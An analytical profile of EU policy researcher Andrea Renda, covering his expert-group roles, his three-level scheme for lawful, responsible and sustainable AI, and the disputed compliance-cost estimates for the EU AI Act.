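# Andrea Renda on AI governance: trustworthy AI, risk-based regulation and European technological sovereignty

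## Renda's roles and the policy setting of his work

Andrea Renda studies how governments, especially the European Union, should regulate digital technology. He is Director of Research at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. He sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI), led a study of what the EU's AI law would cost businesses, and has since argued that Europe should build its own AI capacity as well as make rules. He studied economics at Luiss in Rome, then law and economics at Hamburg and at Rotterdam, where he earned his doctorate.

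### Posts and expert groups

Renda became Director of Research at CEPS on 1 November 2023, according to his staff profile there, *Andrea Renda*. He was previously a senior research fellow, and in both posts he has led the unit on global governance, regulation, innovation and the digital economy. According to the College of Europe's *Andrea RENDA*, he has also been a visiting professor since 2007 at the College, a postgraduate school of European studies in Bruges.

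It is less clear when his professorship at the European University Institute in Florence began. Aspen Institute Romania's *Andrea Renda*, a biography for the academic year 2018–19, does not mention the post. A European University Institute profile does, and it lists him as a current member of the EU's AI expert group, which finished its work in mid-2020. A start in 2019 or 2020 would fit both biographies. OECD's *Andrea Renda*, a biography for a conference in November 2025, lists all three posts as current.

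Renda was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, called for applicants in March 2018. That June, it appointed 52 members from universities, industry and civil society (Branigan, 2018, *European Commission Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, Launches AI Alliance*). The Commission wanted the group to produce ethical guidelines and policy recommendations.

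Renda advises the Commission on research policy through its expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation (ESIR). The group worked from 2017 to 2019, and the Commission revived it in January 2020 with new members and a new brief, as Research Professional News' *Advisers reinstated with sustainability mandate* (2020) reported. Renda belonged to the first version and later became vice-chair, a title he held by about 2023 and still held in November 2025. It is a little less certain that he holds it now. The Commission renewed the group for 2026–27 with 21 experts, according to The Brussels Times' *Renewed EU expert group sets sights on sustainability, defence challenges* (2026), which names only the chair. A Flemish government page, Agentschap Innoveren & Ondernemen's *Expert group on the economic and societal impact of research and innovation*, lists Renda as vice-chair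 for the new term. But it also lists the group's size as 16, which was the figure in 2024, so part of the page may date from the previous term.

Two of Renda's roles are international. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a network of experts on AI. Renda was co-chair of its working group on risk by about 2023 and in November 2025, by which time the group had been renamed risk and accountability. The group compares the many frameworks for managing AI risk and looks for common terms and steps, so that a company working under several of them doesn't have to start over for each one. OECD (2026) drew on the group's work for guidance on how companies should find, prevent and remedy harm from AI. The group has over 100 members, so it is hard to tell how much any one person contributed.

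The other is the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, a joint project of CEPS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The forum brings together outside experts and officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Brookings, it dates from 2019 and Renda is one of its three leaders. Its 29th meeting, *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness*, took place on 31 March 2026.

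Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, made him coordinator of a six-member committee on AI in January 2024. The founding decision, AGCOM's *Istituzione di un comitato sull'intelligenza artificiale nei settori di competenza dell'Autorità* (2024), sets a renewable two-year term without pay. The committee's first full report came out in 2026.

### How the EU makes a law

Much of this advice reaches the Commission before any law exists. That stage is unusually important in the EU because, with few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law. The proposal then goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Both can amend the text, and both must adopt the same version for it to become law. In practice, negotiators from the three institutions settle most differences in closed meetings known as trilogues. A regulation,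 such as the AI Act, binds firms and public bodies directly in every member state, while a directive works through laws that each country has to pass.

"Better regulation" is the Commission's name for its methods of preparing and reviewing laws. Officials consult the public and affected groups, study a law's likely effects before proposing it, and evaluate it after some years in operation.

An impact assessment is the study of a proposed law's likely effects. Officials first describe the problem and explain why the EU should deal with it rather than each country separately. They set objectives and draw up options, always including a baseline of doing nothing new. They estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of each other option against that baseline and work out who would bear them. Then they compare the options and explain how to judge later whether the law has worked. For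 the AI Act, the options ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for every AI system. The Commission chose mandatory rules for high-risk uses and voluntary codes for the rest. An internal watchdog, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reads each assessment in draft. It gave the first draft for the AI Act a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and passed a revised one in March 2021.

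Cost estimates depend heavily on the baseline, which is what firms are assumed to do without the law. If firms would test their products anyway, testing is not a cost of the law, so changing that assumption can change the total considerably. The assessment also covers only the Commission's proposal. Parliament and Council rarely assess their own amendments, so a cost estimate from 2021 may be inaccurate for the law of 2024.

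Renda wrote about the Commission's better regulation agenda before he turned to AI. European Sources Online's catalogue of his publications, *Renda, Andrea*, lists *Too good to be true?*, a CEPS report of May 2015 on the Commission's new better regulation package. His *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a section on what the same agenda means for AI.

### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

When the Commission appointed its expert group in 2018, it asked for ethics guidelines, and a general law on AI was not yet under consideration. The group presented a draft in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019. The non-binding guidelines called for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical, and technically and socially robust.

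Renda's report, produced by a CEPS task force, came out in February 2019, between the two versions of the guidelines. It analysed the draft and recommended improvements, so Renda was commenting publicly on a text from a group he belonged to. The report also looked for existing rules that AI might make obsolete, but it did not advocate radical changes to legislation.

Binding AI law came onto the Commission's agenda in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for its presidency, promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days in office. In that time the Commission produced only a white paper for consultation, published on 19 February 2020. It proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few practices and placed its main duties on "high-risk systems", those whose listed uses pose a serious risk to safety or fundamental rights. Some other systems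 had to meet transparency rules, and the rest faced almost no new obligations. That October, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), a Brookings/CEPS forum report that Renda wrote with four others, described the proposal as the first attempt anywhere at comprehensive AI legislation.

The design sorted systems by use, which left a gap because a model that can write, translate, program and give advice has no single use. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still before Parliament and Council. Renda writes in the opening of the Italian committee's report, AGCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the release forced the legislators to reopen their negotiations. They added separate rules for general-purpose AI and a new supervisor inside the Commission, the AI Office. The negotiators reached a political agreement in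 December 2023, Parliament and Council approved the Act in the spring of 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations due to apply in stages over the following years.

### Whose views a text expresses

Because Renda has so many roles, his name appears on very different kinds of documents, some of which are better evidence of his views than others.

The texts Renda signs alone are the best evidence of his own views, though even these need some care. The 2019 task force report carries only his name, and a notice at the front says that its views are those of the author "writing in a personal capacity" and not necessarily those of CEPS or the task force members. Yet in the summary on the cover, the members themselves call on European leaders to act, and Renda describes the report as an attempt to bring together the ideas from the group's four meetings in 2018. Its 44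 recommendations are therefore positions he was willing to sign in 2019, but some may have come from other participants. The Italian committee's report is easier to attribute because each chapter has a named author. Renda wrote the introduction and the conclusions.

Renda's co-authored work shows what he could agree to, which may be less than, or different from, what he would have written alone. In the 2021 forum report, Kerry and colleagues, including Renda, warned that efforts to boost domestic AI in the name of digital sovereignty can restrict access to data and lead to discriminatory investment, although they accepted that worries about dependence on other countries had also produced legitimate industrial policy. Renda has since pressed for more European capacity, including a pooled research body modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. This is weak evidence that he changed his mind,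 because four other people signed the warning and the idea of a "CERN for AI" already appears in the 2019 report that he signed alone.

Studies commissioned by public bodies are the weakest evidence of Renda's own views. The most relevant one here is the 2021 study of compliance costs for the Commission. In such work, the client sets the questions and often the method, and usually comments on drafts before accepting the result. A team does the research. The study's question is also narrow, since a researcher can estimate what a rule would cost under stated assumptions whether they think the rule is good, bad or irrelevant. The study is good evidence of how Renda and his colleagues calculated, and readers can fairly hold them responsible for those calculations. The texts he signs alone are better evidence of whether he favoured the law.

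### Funding

Renda is the sole author of *Operationalising the governance of Horizon Europe* (Renda, 2025), a report on the EU's research programme that carries a similar notice about personal views, but the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds health research, financed the project behind it.

The 2018 task force charged its participants. The notice for its second meeting, CEPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rates:

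| Participant | Fee (EUR) |
|---|---|
| Non-members of CEPS | 5,000 |
| Corporate members of CEPS | 1,500 |
| Small and medium-sized firms, industry associations | 500 |
| Civil society organisations, academics | 300 |

Renda chaired the task force and wrote its report. Only task force members could attend the meeting, where the speakers included Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department. Non-members who decided to join CEPS could ask for a discount. The price list doesn't show how many participants paid each rate, and it doesn't support a claim that paying bought influence over the report.

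According to PubAffairs Bruxelles, Renda held the "Google Chair" in digital innovation at the College of Europe from September 2017 to August 2020. The task force and his time on the Commission's expert group fell within this period. The College's page, *Google Chair in Digital Innovation*, lists a course, a lecture series that he opened in January 2018 and a conference that April, and shows that the chair no longer existed by September 2020. It does not state who paid for the chair or on what terms. The chair is relevant to reading what he wrote about large platforms in those years, but the overlap is not evidence that it affected his conclusions. Anyone looking for an effect could start with two pieces in the European Sources Online catalogue, a June 2015 commentary on the Commission's investigations of Google and Gazprom and an April 2019 commentary, *Europe's big tech contradiction*.

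The EU has funded some of Renda's projects while he advised its institutions and assessed their laws. CEPS lists two EU-funded projects in which he had a leading part, one on the social and economic effects of COVID-19 and one that supported the working groups of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. In November 2025 he also had one company directorship, a non-executive seat on the board of Canonical, which produces the open-source operating system Ubuntu.

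## Trustworthy, human-centric and sustainable AI

In his task force report of February 2019, Renda objected that the expert group's draft guidelines set out their principles as a flat list. He proposed sorting them into three levels by how binding they should be. The top level ties AI to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 social, economic and environmental goals that 193 countries agreed in 2015 to pursue until 2030.

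### The three levels

| Level | Principles | Who has to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawful AI | Do no harm; protect people's integrity, security and privacy; respect human dignity, including the right not to suffer discrimination; protect free choice and the democratic process | Everyone who develops, sells or deploys AI in the EU |
| 2. Responsible AI | Complement people; monitor and control the system at every stage; make it transparent and explainable | Nobody in general, though some laws make parts of it binding |
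| 3. Sustainable AI | Do good; limit carbon emissions; support decent work, education, women's empowerment, and innovation and infrastructure | Public bodies and their suppliers, publicly funded research, and possibly sectors such as healthcare |

Level 1 restates duties that Renda thought EU law already imposed. Some are fairly precise, such as those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Others come from the EU treaties, and he accepted that companies would find these harder to interpret. They are also less certain to bind companies directly, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mainly constrains EU institutions and national authorities.

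Renda distinguished between a system's design and its effects because he didn't want to discourage innovation. A system built to discriminate is unlawful, while one that turns out to discriminate unlawfully without anyone intending it is not unlawful in itself, but its developer, vendor or distributor is liable. Liability would probably cover most cases, because bias in AI is often unintended. In one of Renda's examples, Xerox had a recruiting algorithm that favoured applicants who lived near the workplace, since they tended to stay longer. The company reportedly noticed in 2012, before using it, that this would exclude minorities, who tended to live further away because of housing prices.

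Level 2 is voluntary because the right practice depends on how the AI is used. A patient may need an explanation of a diagnosis, but a factory may not need one from the software that schedules its machines. However, the GDPR already requires some explanation when a system uses personal data to make automated decisions about people.

Level 3 includes the other two. Renda would have required it for AI that public authorities buy or use to deliver services, for AI in EU research and investment programmes, and for products on a planned EU platform offering ready-made AI. Healthcare might follow after an impact assessment. He opposed a general duty to "do good" because it would rule out most AI systems in use, which companies had built for profit. An advertising system, for example, could comply fully with level 1 and still fail to meet that duty. He held public services to a higher standard partly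 because he feared poorer people would end up with "junk AI", such as cheap and inaccurate bots in place of doctors or small claims judges.

### The argument for a ranking

One passage of the draft gave users a right to opt out of direct or indirect decision-making by AI. Renda pointed out that if authorities enforced this right, a border officer, tax inspector or doctor might have to stop using a piece of software whenever one person objected. Employers might also have to meet new standards for every job that involves working with AI. He called this "massive over-regulation". If nobody enforced the right, it would remain "wishful thinking", like many earlier declarations on AI. With a ranking, authorities could enforce level 1 everywhere and require the rest only where the use justified it.

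This is a good argument against the opt-out right but a weaker one against the draft as a whole. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) were explicitly non-binding, and the group accepted that a system recommending songs needs different treatment from one recommending medical care. Unenforced principles can also change behaviour. Renda himself expected consultancies to use the final guidelines as a benchmark for the products they sold, and large technology companies to demand the same of their suppliers.

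A ranking also can't settle conflicts between principles at the same level, such as privacy and non-discrimination, which both belong to level 1. Renda gives the example of a lender that refuses someone credit because, on average, members of that person's ethnic group repay less often. More personal data would let the lender judge the applicant individually, but the applicant would have less privacy.

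### A worked example: a city buys predictive policing software

Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crimes will occur or who is likely to be involved. Renda put it on a list of "problematic" uses that needed detailed guidance. He kept a separate list for prohibited uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons for which no human is accountable.

Suppose a city wants to buy such a system. At level 1, the city must ask whether the supplier designed it to treat an ethnic group differently. If so, the purchase is unlawful. If the system has that effect without being designed to, the supplier may be liable, but the scheme sets no threshold at which unequal effects become unlawful. The city must also check privacy law, which for police work means a separate 2016 EU directive, not the GDPR.

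Level 2 would be optional for a private buyer, but the city has to meet it because level 3, which applies to public purchases, includes it. Someone must therefore check the source data, how the data was cleaned, the algorithm and the results. Renda also thought police algorithms, like medical ones, could need a person involved in each decision. The supplier must disclose what data it used and who trained the system, but it may keep the algorithm secret.

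The scheme is much less helpful on the main worry about predictive policing. Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happened. If the software sends more officers to a district, they will record more crime there, and the next forecast will send even more officers. Level 2 would require the city to look for this feedback, but it sets no limit on how much distortion is acceptable. Level 3 adds little, because Renda's preliminary list leaves out the two Sustainable Development Goals that seem most relevant, on inequality and justice. The city would have clear instructions on the carbon footprint of its software but only a general duty to "do good" on the fairness of its policing.

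### Human-centric AI as complementarity

The expert group's draft defined "human-centric" AI as AI meant to put human values first and increase people's well-being. Renda more specifically wanted AI to complement people, with each doing what they are better at. He thought people were better at setting goals, using common sense and making value judgments, while machines were better at finding patterns and handling statistics.

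His main example is the detection of breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. AI reduced errors considerably, but only when it worked with an expert pathologist. The figures come from a 2016 White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*:

| Who examined the images | Error rate |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.5% |
| Pathologist alone | 3.5% |
| Both together | 0.5% |

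Combining a doctor with an image-recognition system works because they make different mistakes. Renda notes that such systems could make bizarre errors without detecting that a result was implausible, which a doctor would see at once. But this result concerns systems from 2016. If a system becomes much more accurate than the doctor, the doctor may overrule it mostly when it is right, and the combination could then do worse than the system alone.

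Renda's other argument for keeping people involved is about responsibility, and it applies whether or not people are more accurate than the system. He distinguished between a person taking part in every decision, being able to intervene, and being answerable for what the system does. He generally preferred the last, because it gives people harmed by the system someone to claim against, and because involving a person in every decision would make little sense in a self-driving car or a highly automated supply chain. He also warned that the law could defeat the purpose of involving people. If doctors risk liability when they overrule an algorithm but not when they follow it, they will follow it even when it is obviously wrong.

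In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel but didn't react in time. Renda cited the crash as a failure of full automation, but it fits the argument about responsibility better than the one about accuracy.

Complementarity reappears in Renda's work for ESIR, the Commission's expert group on research policy. In the brief *Industry 5.0*, he and 14 co-authors wanted industry to adopt technology that complements human abilities "whenever possible" (Dixson-Declève, Balland and colleagues, 2022). A smaller group that included him followed it with a paper on job quality, *Industry 5.0 and the Future of Work* (Dixson-Declève, Dunlop and colleagues, 2023). The European Commission's web page *Industry 5.0* lists the EU's human-centric approach to AI among the policies that put the concept into practice. That isn't good evidence of ESIR's influence,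 since the AI expert group was already using the term "human-centric" in 2018.

### How the scheme compares with the guidelines

The December 2018 draft said that AI should have an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and should be technically robust. It listed five principles (do good, do no harm, human autonomy, justice and explicability) and ten requirements under these two components. Renda thought the requirements overlapped and some went too far. "Design for all", for instance, made little sense for a diagnostic tool that only doctors would use. He also asked what would happen to a system that failed a requirement. The draft called for transparency, but it was unclear whether an AI system that nobody could explain would be illegal or merely unethical.

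The final version of April 2019 was closer to his proposals in several ways. It made obeying the law a separate component instead of part of the "ethical purpose", and reduced the ten requirements to seven, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Engadget's *The EU releases guidelines to encourage ethical AI development* (2019) does not include "do good" in its list of ethical principles. Renda had complained that the draft treated sustainability as purely environmental, and the final text has a requirement on "societal and environmental well-being". The group also wrote more about conflicts between requirements, as Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* noted.

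But the group did not adopt the ranking. The summary of its final text, reproduced on the IT Law Wiki, describes each of the three components as "necessary but not sufficient". Every trustworthy system therefore needs all three, whereas Renda would have let most systems stop at level 1. According to Hughes-Jennett's *New Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group also concentrated its guidance on the ethical and robust components, although Renda had wanted it to tell companies which uses were illegal.

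It is hard to say whether Renda caused any of the changes, since he was one of the group's 52 members and the consultation brought in more than 500 comments. The dates don't help much either, because slides by Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, refer to points that the members had agreed on 14 February, the day before CEPS published Renda's report. He and others may have made the same arguments inside the group earlier.

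The Commission later treated sustainability much as Renda had, at least for private companies. It left environmental and social well-being out of the duties in its 2021 AI Act proposal because it considered them "too vague for a legal act", according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

### The twin transition and AI's energy use

Renda regretted in 2019 that the Commission's plan for AI investment did not link AI to the Sustainable Development Goals. He made the same complaint about the draft guidelines, although the draft mentions that AI can help achieve the goals. He thought Europe could best lead the world in aligning AI with them. The EU soon adopted a related aim, the "twin transition", under which digitalisation and environmental policy should support each other. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Twin transition* traces this aim to the Commission's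 2020 industrial strategy. The twin transition can be read as a later form of level 3, extended from public purchases to the whole economy.

The 2022 ESIR brief is the fullest treatment that carries Renda's name. Dixson-Declève and colleagues write that digital technology can cut environmental harm by raising efficiency and transparency, providing new design tools and business models, and helping firms to repair, reuse and remanufacture products. Processing data close to where it arises would also reduce traffic to distant data centres. They do not spell out the steps, but AI can, for example, use sensor records of a machine's or building's energy and material use to find waste and adjust the controls. Records of a product's contents and condition also make it easier to repair or reuse, so factories need fewer new materials.

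Their section on digital technology has no estimate of how much all this would save, and they did not think it would happen by itself. They argued that online platforms funded by advertising encourage people to buy more and expect instant delivery, which increases emissions from transport. Without a change of direction, they wrote, the digital economy was "a very shaky pillar" of the twin transition. They also warned that the internet was on track to produce 14% of global emissions by 2040, but cited no source for the figure.

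Renda had been less worried about energy use in 2019. He cited an estimate that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2014, about 1% of the world total, and noted that larger and more efficient centres were helping to keep consumption flat. He expected better chips and AI itself to solve most of the problem.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, more than twice the 2014 estimate. It projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, with AI as the main driver of the growth. Annual use would rise by about 530 TWh, roughly 2.7 times what all data centres used in 2014.

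These figures count electricity, not emissions, and leave out whatever AI saves elsewhere, for example through the smarter energy grids and better environmental monitoring mentioned in ESG Post's *AI and digitalisation*. They therefore don't show that AI is bad for the environment overall. According to the European Environment Agency's *Europe must steer AI and digitalisation to support its green transition* (2026), the outcome depends on policy.

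One weakness of level 3 is that the measure Renda suggested for data centres, power usage effectiveness, rewards efficient cooling but does not limit total power consumption. It is the total power a centre draws divided by the power that goes into computing and storage. A centre that draws 12 megawatts and uses 10 for computing scores 1.2. If it doubles in size and draws 24 megawatts to use 20, it still scores 1.2. Level 3 would also be mandatory mainly for public purchases and publicly funded projects, while private companies are building most of the new AI facilities.

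### Objections to trustworthy AI

In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy, not machines. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. The draft partly anticipates his objection by extending trust to the laws that govern AI and the companies that make it. Renda's levels avoid the objection more directly, because level 1 concerns whether a system is lawful, not whether it deserves trust.

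The other main objection is that industry had too much influence. In his slides, Metzinger counts 23 company representatives among the 52 members, and only four philosophers. He led the work on "red lines", uses of AI that the EU should never allow. EUobserver reported that the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove the word "non-negotiable" after industry members threatened to leave. Metzinger calls this kind of process "ethics washing", in which companies take part in ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation.

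At least one deletion came from academics rather than industry. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw unless the group removed a passage on long-term risks such as superintelligence. The Commission proposed a binding law two years later, so if companies had hoped to prevent regulation altogether, they failed.

Renda's report went further than the final guidelines by proposing a list of prohibited uses, and he wanted the EU to rule out social credit scoring as too intrusive and discriminatory. But he opposed mandatory standards and preferred to start with self-regulation monitored by the Commission.

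EUobserver also reported that Google had paid for Renda's chair at the College of Europe, and that Google, Facebook and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS and took part in the task force. Renda replied that he had been an independent member of the expert group and that neither post had interfered with his work there. He said that Google had no part in choosing him for the chair and never interfered in what he did, and that as an academic he did "not take sides with any private or public power".

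That answers the charge that Google directed his work. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, made a different point to EUobserver. He said that money doesn't necessarily change anyone's opinion, but that academics critical of large technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. Their views may then be scarcer among the experts governments consult, even if all those experts are independent.

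## Risk-based regulation and the estimation of its costs

In 2019 Renda wanted the EU to try self-regulation before writing binding rules for AI. Two years later, he led the Commission's study of what a binding law would cost. The study put the cost of meeting the law's main requirements at EUR 347–726 million for the EU in 2025. An American think tank used the same study to estimate a cost of EUR 31 billion over five years. Most of the difference comes from the share of AI systems assumed to be high-risk.

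### Self-regulation first

Renda called his 2019 proposal "monitored self-regulation". Companies would follow the ethics guidelines voluntarily while the Commission watched the market. If that didn't work, the Commission could consider co-regulation, in which private bodies write or enforce part of the rules and the law acts as a backstop. The GDPR, the EU's network security directive and the legal duties in level 1 of his scheme would stay binding throughout.

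Renda thought a badly designed rule would be hard to undo in a field that changed so quickly. He also thought most AI applications raised no serious ethical problems, so forcing all of them to meet the full guidelines would burden European firms for little benefit. The task force was therefore unconvinced by the idea of "AI as the new GDPR".

Products that did raise ethical concerns could go through a regulatory sandbox, where a firm tests a product under supervision before selling it. The sandbox could not suspend the duties in level 1. Renda also wanted to let developers challenge an existing rule by showing that a different business model would protect users better.

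Renda advised the Commission not to rely only on cost-benefit analysis, which converts a rule's effects into money. Officials using it to assess a rule against biased hiring software need to put a price on each case of discrimination the rule prevents. He preferred multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option separately on aims such as rights, safety and cost. This avoids the artificial price, but someone still has to decide how much each aim counts, and that choice can determine the result.

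The AI Act proposal kept some of this approach. It placed almost no new duties on most systems and provided for sandboxes. But the Commission proposed binding rules for high-risk systems just two years after the final guidelines. The 2021 study found strong evidence that some uses of AI could harm fundamental rights. That is a good reason to act, but it doesn't show that self-regulation had failed, which was Renda's condition in 2019.

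The study gave the Commission cost estimates for covering all AI systems or only the high-risk ones, but did not recommend a law. A better guide to Renda's opinion is *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2022 CEPS paper he wrote with Alex Engler. They welcomed the proposed Act as ambitious but criticised how it divided responsibility between companies.

### The cost of one AI unit

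In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used the Standard Cost Model, which was first developed in the Netherlands to measure administrative burdens. Under this model, researchers list the tasks a law requires, estimate how long each takes, and multiply the time by a wage. Renda and his colleagues adapted standard times from the German government and assumed EUR 32 an hour, the average in the information and communication sector.

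They calculated costs for an "AI unit", meaning EUR 170,000 worth of AI development. A system that costs EUR 340,000 to develop counts as two units. The five requirements came from the Commission's 2020 white paper:

| Requirement | Cost per AI unit (EUR) |
|---|---|
| Training data | 2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 4,390 |
| Provision of information | 3,627 |
| Human oversight | 7,764 |
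| Robustness and accuracy | 10,733 |
| **Total** | **29,277** |

The total is about 17% of the cost of development. It consists of EUR 10,977 for 343 hours of work, EUR 12,800 for a fifth of a full-time employee's time, EUR 5,000 for security testing and EUR 500 for extra data.

Wages make up about four fifths of the total cost. At a workshop on the estimates, most experts said that EUR 32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. If the true wage were twice as high, the cost would rise to about EUR 53,000, or 31% of the development cost.

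The method also assumes that compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs, so a system that costs EUR 17,000 to develop is estimated to need only EUR 2,928 for compliance. This is probably too low for cheap systems, because their developers have to read the same law as everyone else.

### From one unit to the whole economy

To estimate the cost for the EU, the researchers divided forecasts of AI spending by EUR 170,000 and multiplied the resulting number of units by the cost of each. They used two market forecasts because the industry's growth was so uncertain. The figures for 2025 were:

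| Step | Lower forecast | Upper forecast |
|---|---|---|
| EU spending on AI | EUR 31.7 billion | EUR 66.3 billion |
| Number of AI units | 186,000 | 390,000 |
| Cost if all units must comply | EUR 5.5 billion | EUR 11.4 billion |
| After a 36% reduction for business as usual and learning | EUR 3.5 billion | EUR 7.3 billion |
| If 10% of units are high-risk | EUR 347 million | EUR 726 million |

The study's summary gives a range of EUR 1.6–3.3 billion, but that is for the whole world.

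The 36% reduction lowers the cost per unit to EUR 18,629, or 11% of the development cost. Only about 9 of the 36 percentage points reflect how prepared firms already were. The researchers ranked sectors by how heavily they used data and assumed that IT, the highest-ranked, would save half the cost, while transport would save less than 6%. The rest comes from an assumption that other sectors would catch up with IT by 2025 as they learned the rules.

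Heavy use of data is a poor measure of how prepared an industry is for the AI Act. By this measure, hotels and restaurants were almost twice as prepared as manufacturers, although many manufacturers have long experience of testing products for safety. The pace of learning was also an assumption, and it relied on the law taking effect in 2022.

The 10% share matters even more. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the real share, which would depend on the final definition of high-risk. The Commission expected it to be 5–15%. Applying that range to the upper forecast gives a cost of about EUR 360 million to EUR 1.1 billion.

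### Certification, quality management and legal fees

These totals cover only the five requirements. Renda and colleagues estimated separately that an outside examination would cost EUR 16,800–23,000 per unit, including the firm's own paperwork. Adding this cost would double the upper estimate for 2025 to about EUR 1.5 billion. That figure is probably too high because it includes an outside examination for every high-risk unit, whereas the final Act lets most providers of the listed high-risk uses assess their own systems.

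A quality management system costs much more. It is a company's documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The estimates came from Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a medical device firm with 100 employees:

| | Firm with no existing system (EUR) | Firm upgrading its system (EUR) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost, including one product | 193,000–330,050 | 117,750–174,800 |
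| Yearly cost afterwards | 71,400 | 71,400 |

The total for the EU leaves out the cost of quality management systems, although the proposal required every provider of a high-risk system to have one. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defended a similar omission from the impact assessment by saying that most companies making AI already had such systems, so including the cost would be "misleading". That is a fair reason to leave out the cost of a new system for established firms, but not for start-ups. Renda and colleagues themselves warned that the initial cost could keep small firms out of the market.

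They also excluded outside legal advice, because needs varied too much between firms. Companies had told them it was an important cost and quoted rates of EUR 250–1,600 an hour. Ten hours would add EUR 2,500–16,000, and the higher figure is more than half the estimated cost of all five requirements.

### The dispute over EUR 31 billion

The Center for Data Innovation published its own figures in the summer of 2021. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry American think tank. In the Center's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also put the cost for a small firm at up to EUR 400,000 and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. CEPS responded that September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

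CEPS argued that the EUR 31 billion came from applying the 17% to all AI investment. The study's upper forecast supports this, since EU investment from 2021 to 2025 totals EUR 182 billion, and 17% of that is EUR 31 billion. With the study's own reduction and its 10% share, the five-year total would be about EUR 2.4 billion.

A Commission official made the same objection in Tech Monitor. Mueller replied that the 10% was arbitrary and that up to 35% of the economy was in sectors the Act called high-risk. Mueller was right that the study had assumed the share rather than measured it. But the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers AI that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not timetabling tools. Even if 35% of all AI were high-risk, the five-year cost would be about EUR 11 billion before any reduction, roughly a third of Mueller's figure.

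CEPS also objected that Mueller had ignored what companies already do. The Commission similarly told Tech Monitor that companies had to make their systems accurate and robust anyway to sell them. Mueller replied that, if this was true, it undermined the need for the law. This doesn't follow, because a law can target companies that don't test while costing little to those that do. CEPS had a weaker case on the size of the reduction, since most of the 36% came from assumed learning, not existing practice.

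CEPS handled the figure for small firms less well. It said that its own numbers were different and guessed that Mueller had added two of them together. But the total of EUR 401,450 appears in the study, for a firm of 100 employees with no quality management system. Mueller wrongly applied it to a firm with up to 50 employees or a turnover of EUR 10 million. The study's figure for 50 employees is EUR 216,000–319,000 in the first year.

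Mueller said that EUR 400,000 would take about 40% of such a firm's profits, which implies a profit of EUR 1 million. With the study's figures for 50 employees, the share is 22–32% in the first year and about 7% afterwards. That is still a heavy burden, so Mueller was right that newcomers would be at a disadvantage. The claim became less accurate as it spread, with a paper published by Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, turning the maximum into a minimum by putting the cost of a quality management system at "at least" EUR 400,000.

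CEPS did not address the predicted 20% fall in investment. That prediction has the same problem as the EUR 31 billion figure, because a cost that affects only high-risk systems gives little reason to invest less in other systems.

Meeri Haataja, who runs the AI governance company Saidot, and Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, made a separate critique in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They pointed out that the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS study were separate documents. The Commission had deliberately left out some costs that appear in the study. Mueller had missed this and attributed the study's numbers to the Commission. But for the same reason, the Commission can't use its lower figures as proof that the study's higher ones are wrong.

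Haataja and Bryson applauded the law overall in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act and How We Could Make it Even Better* (2022), and Haataja's company works in a field that benefits from regulation, so they were not neutral. But they criticised the proposal for requiring datasets "free of bias", which they considered impossible. If they were right, the study's figure of EUR 2,763 for training data could only cover a reasonable effort, not full compliance.

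The consultancy Intellera (2022) tried to adapt the study's method to a single small firm. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, applying the method directly gave a cost of about EUR 4 million, while Intellera's own re-estimate was EUR 301,200. The method was meant for a whole economy and is much less reliable for one company.

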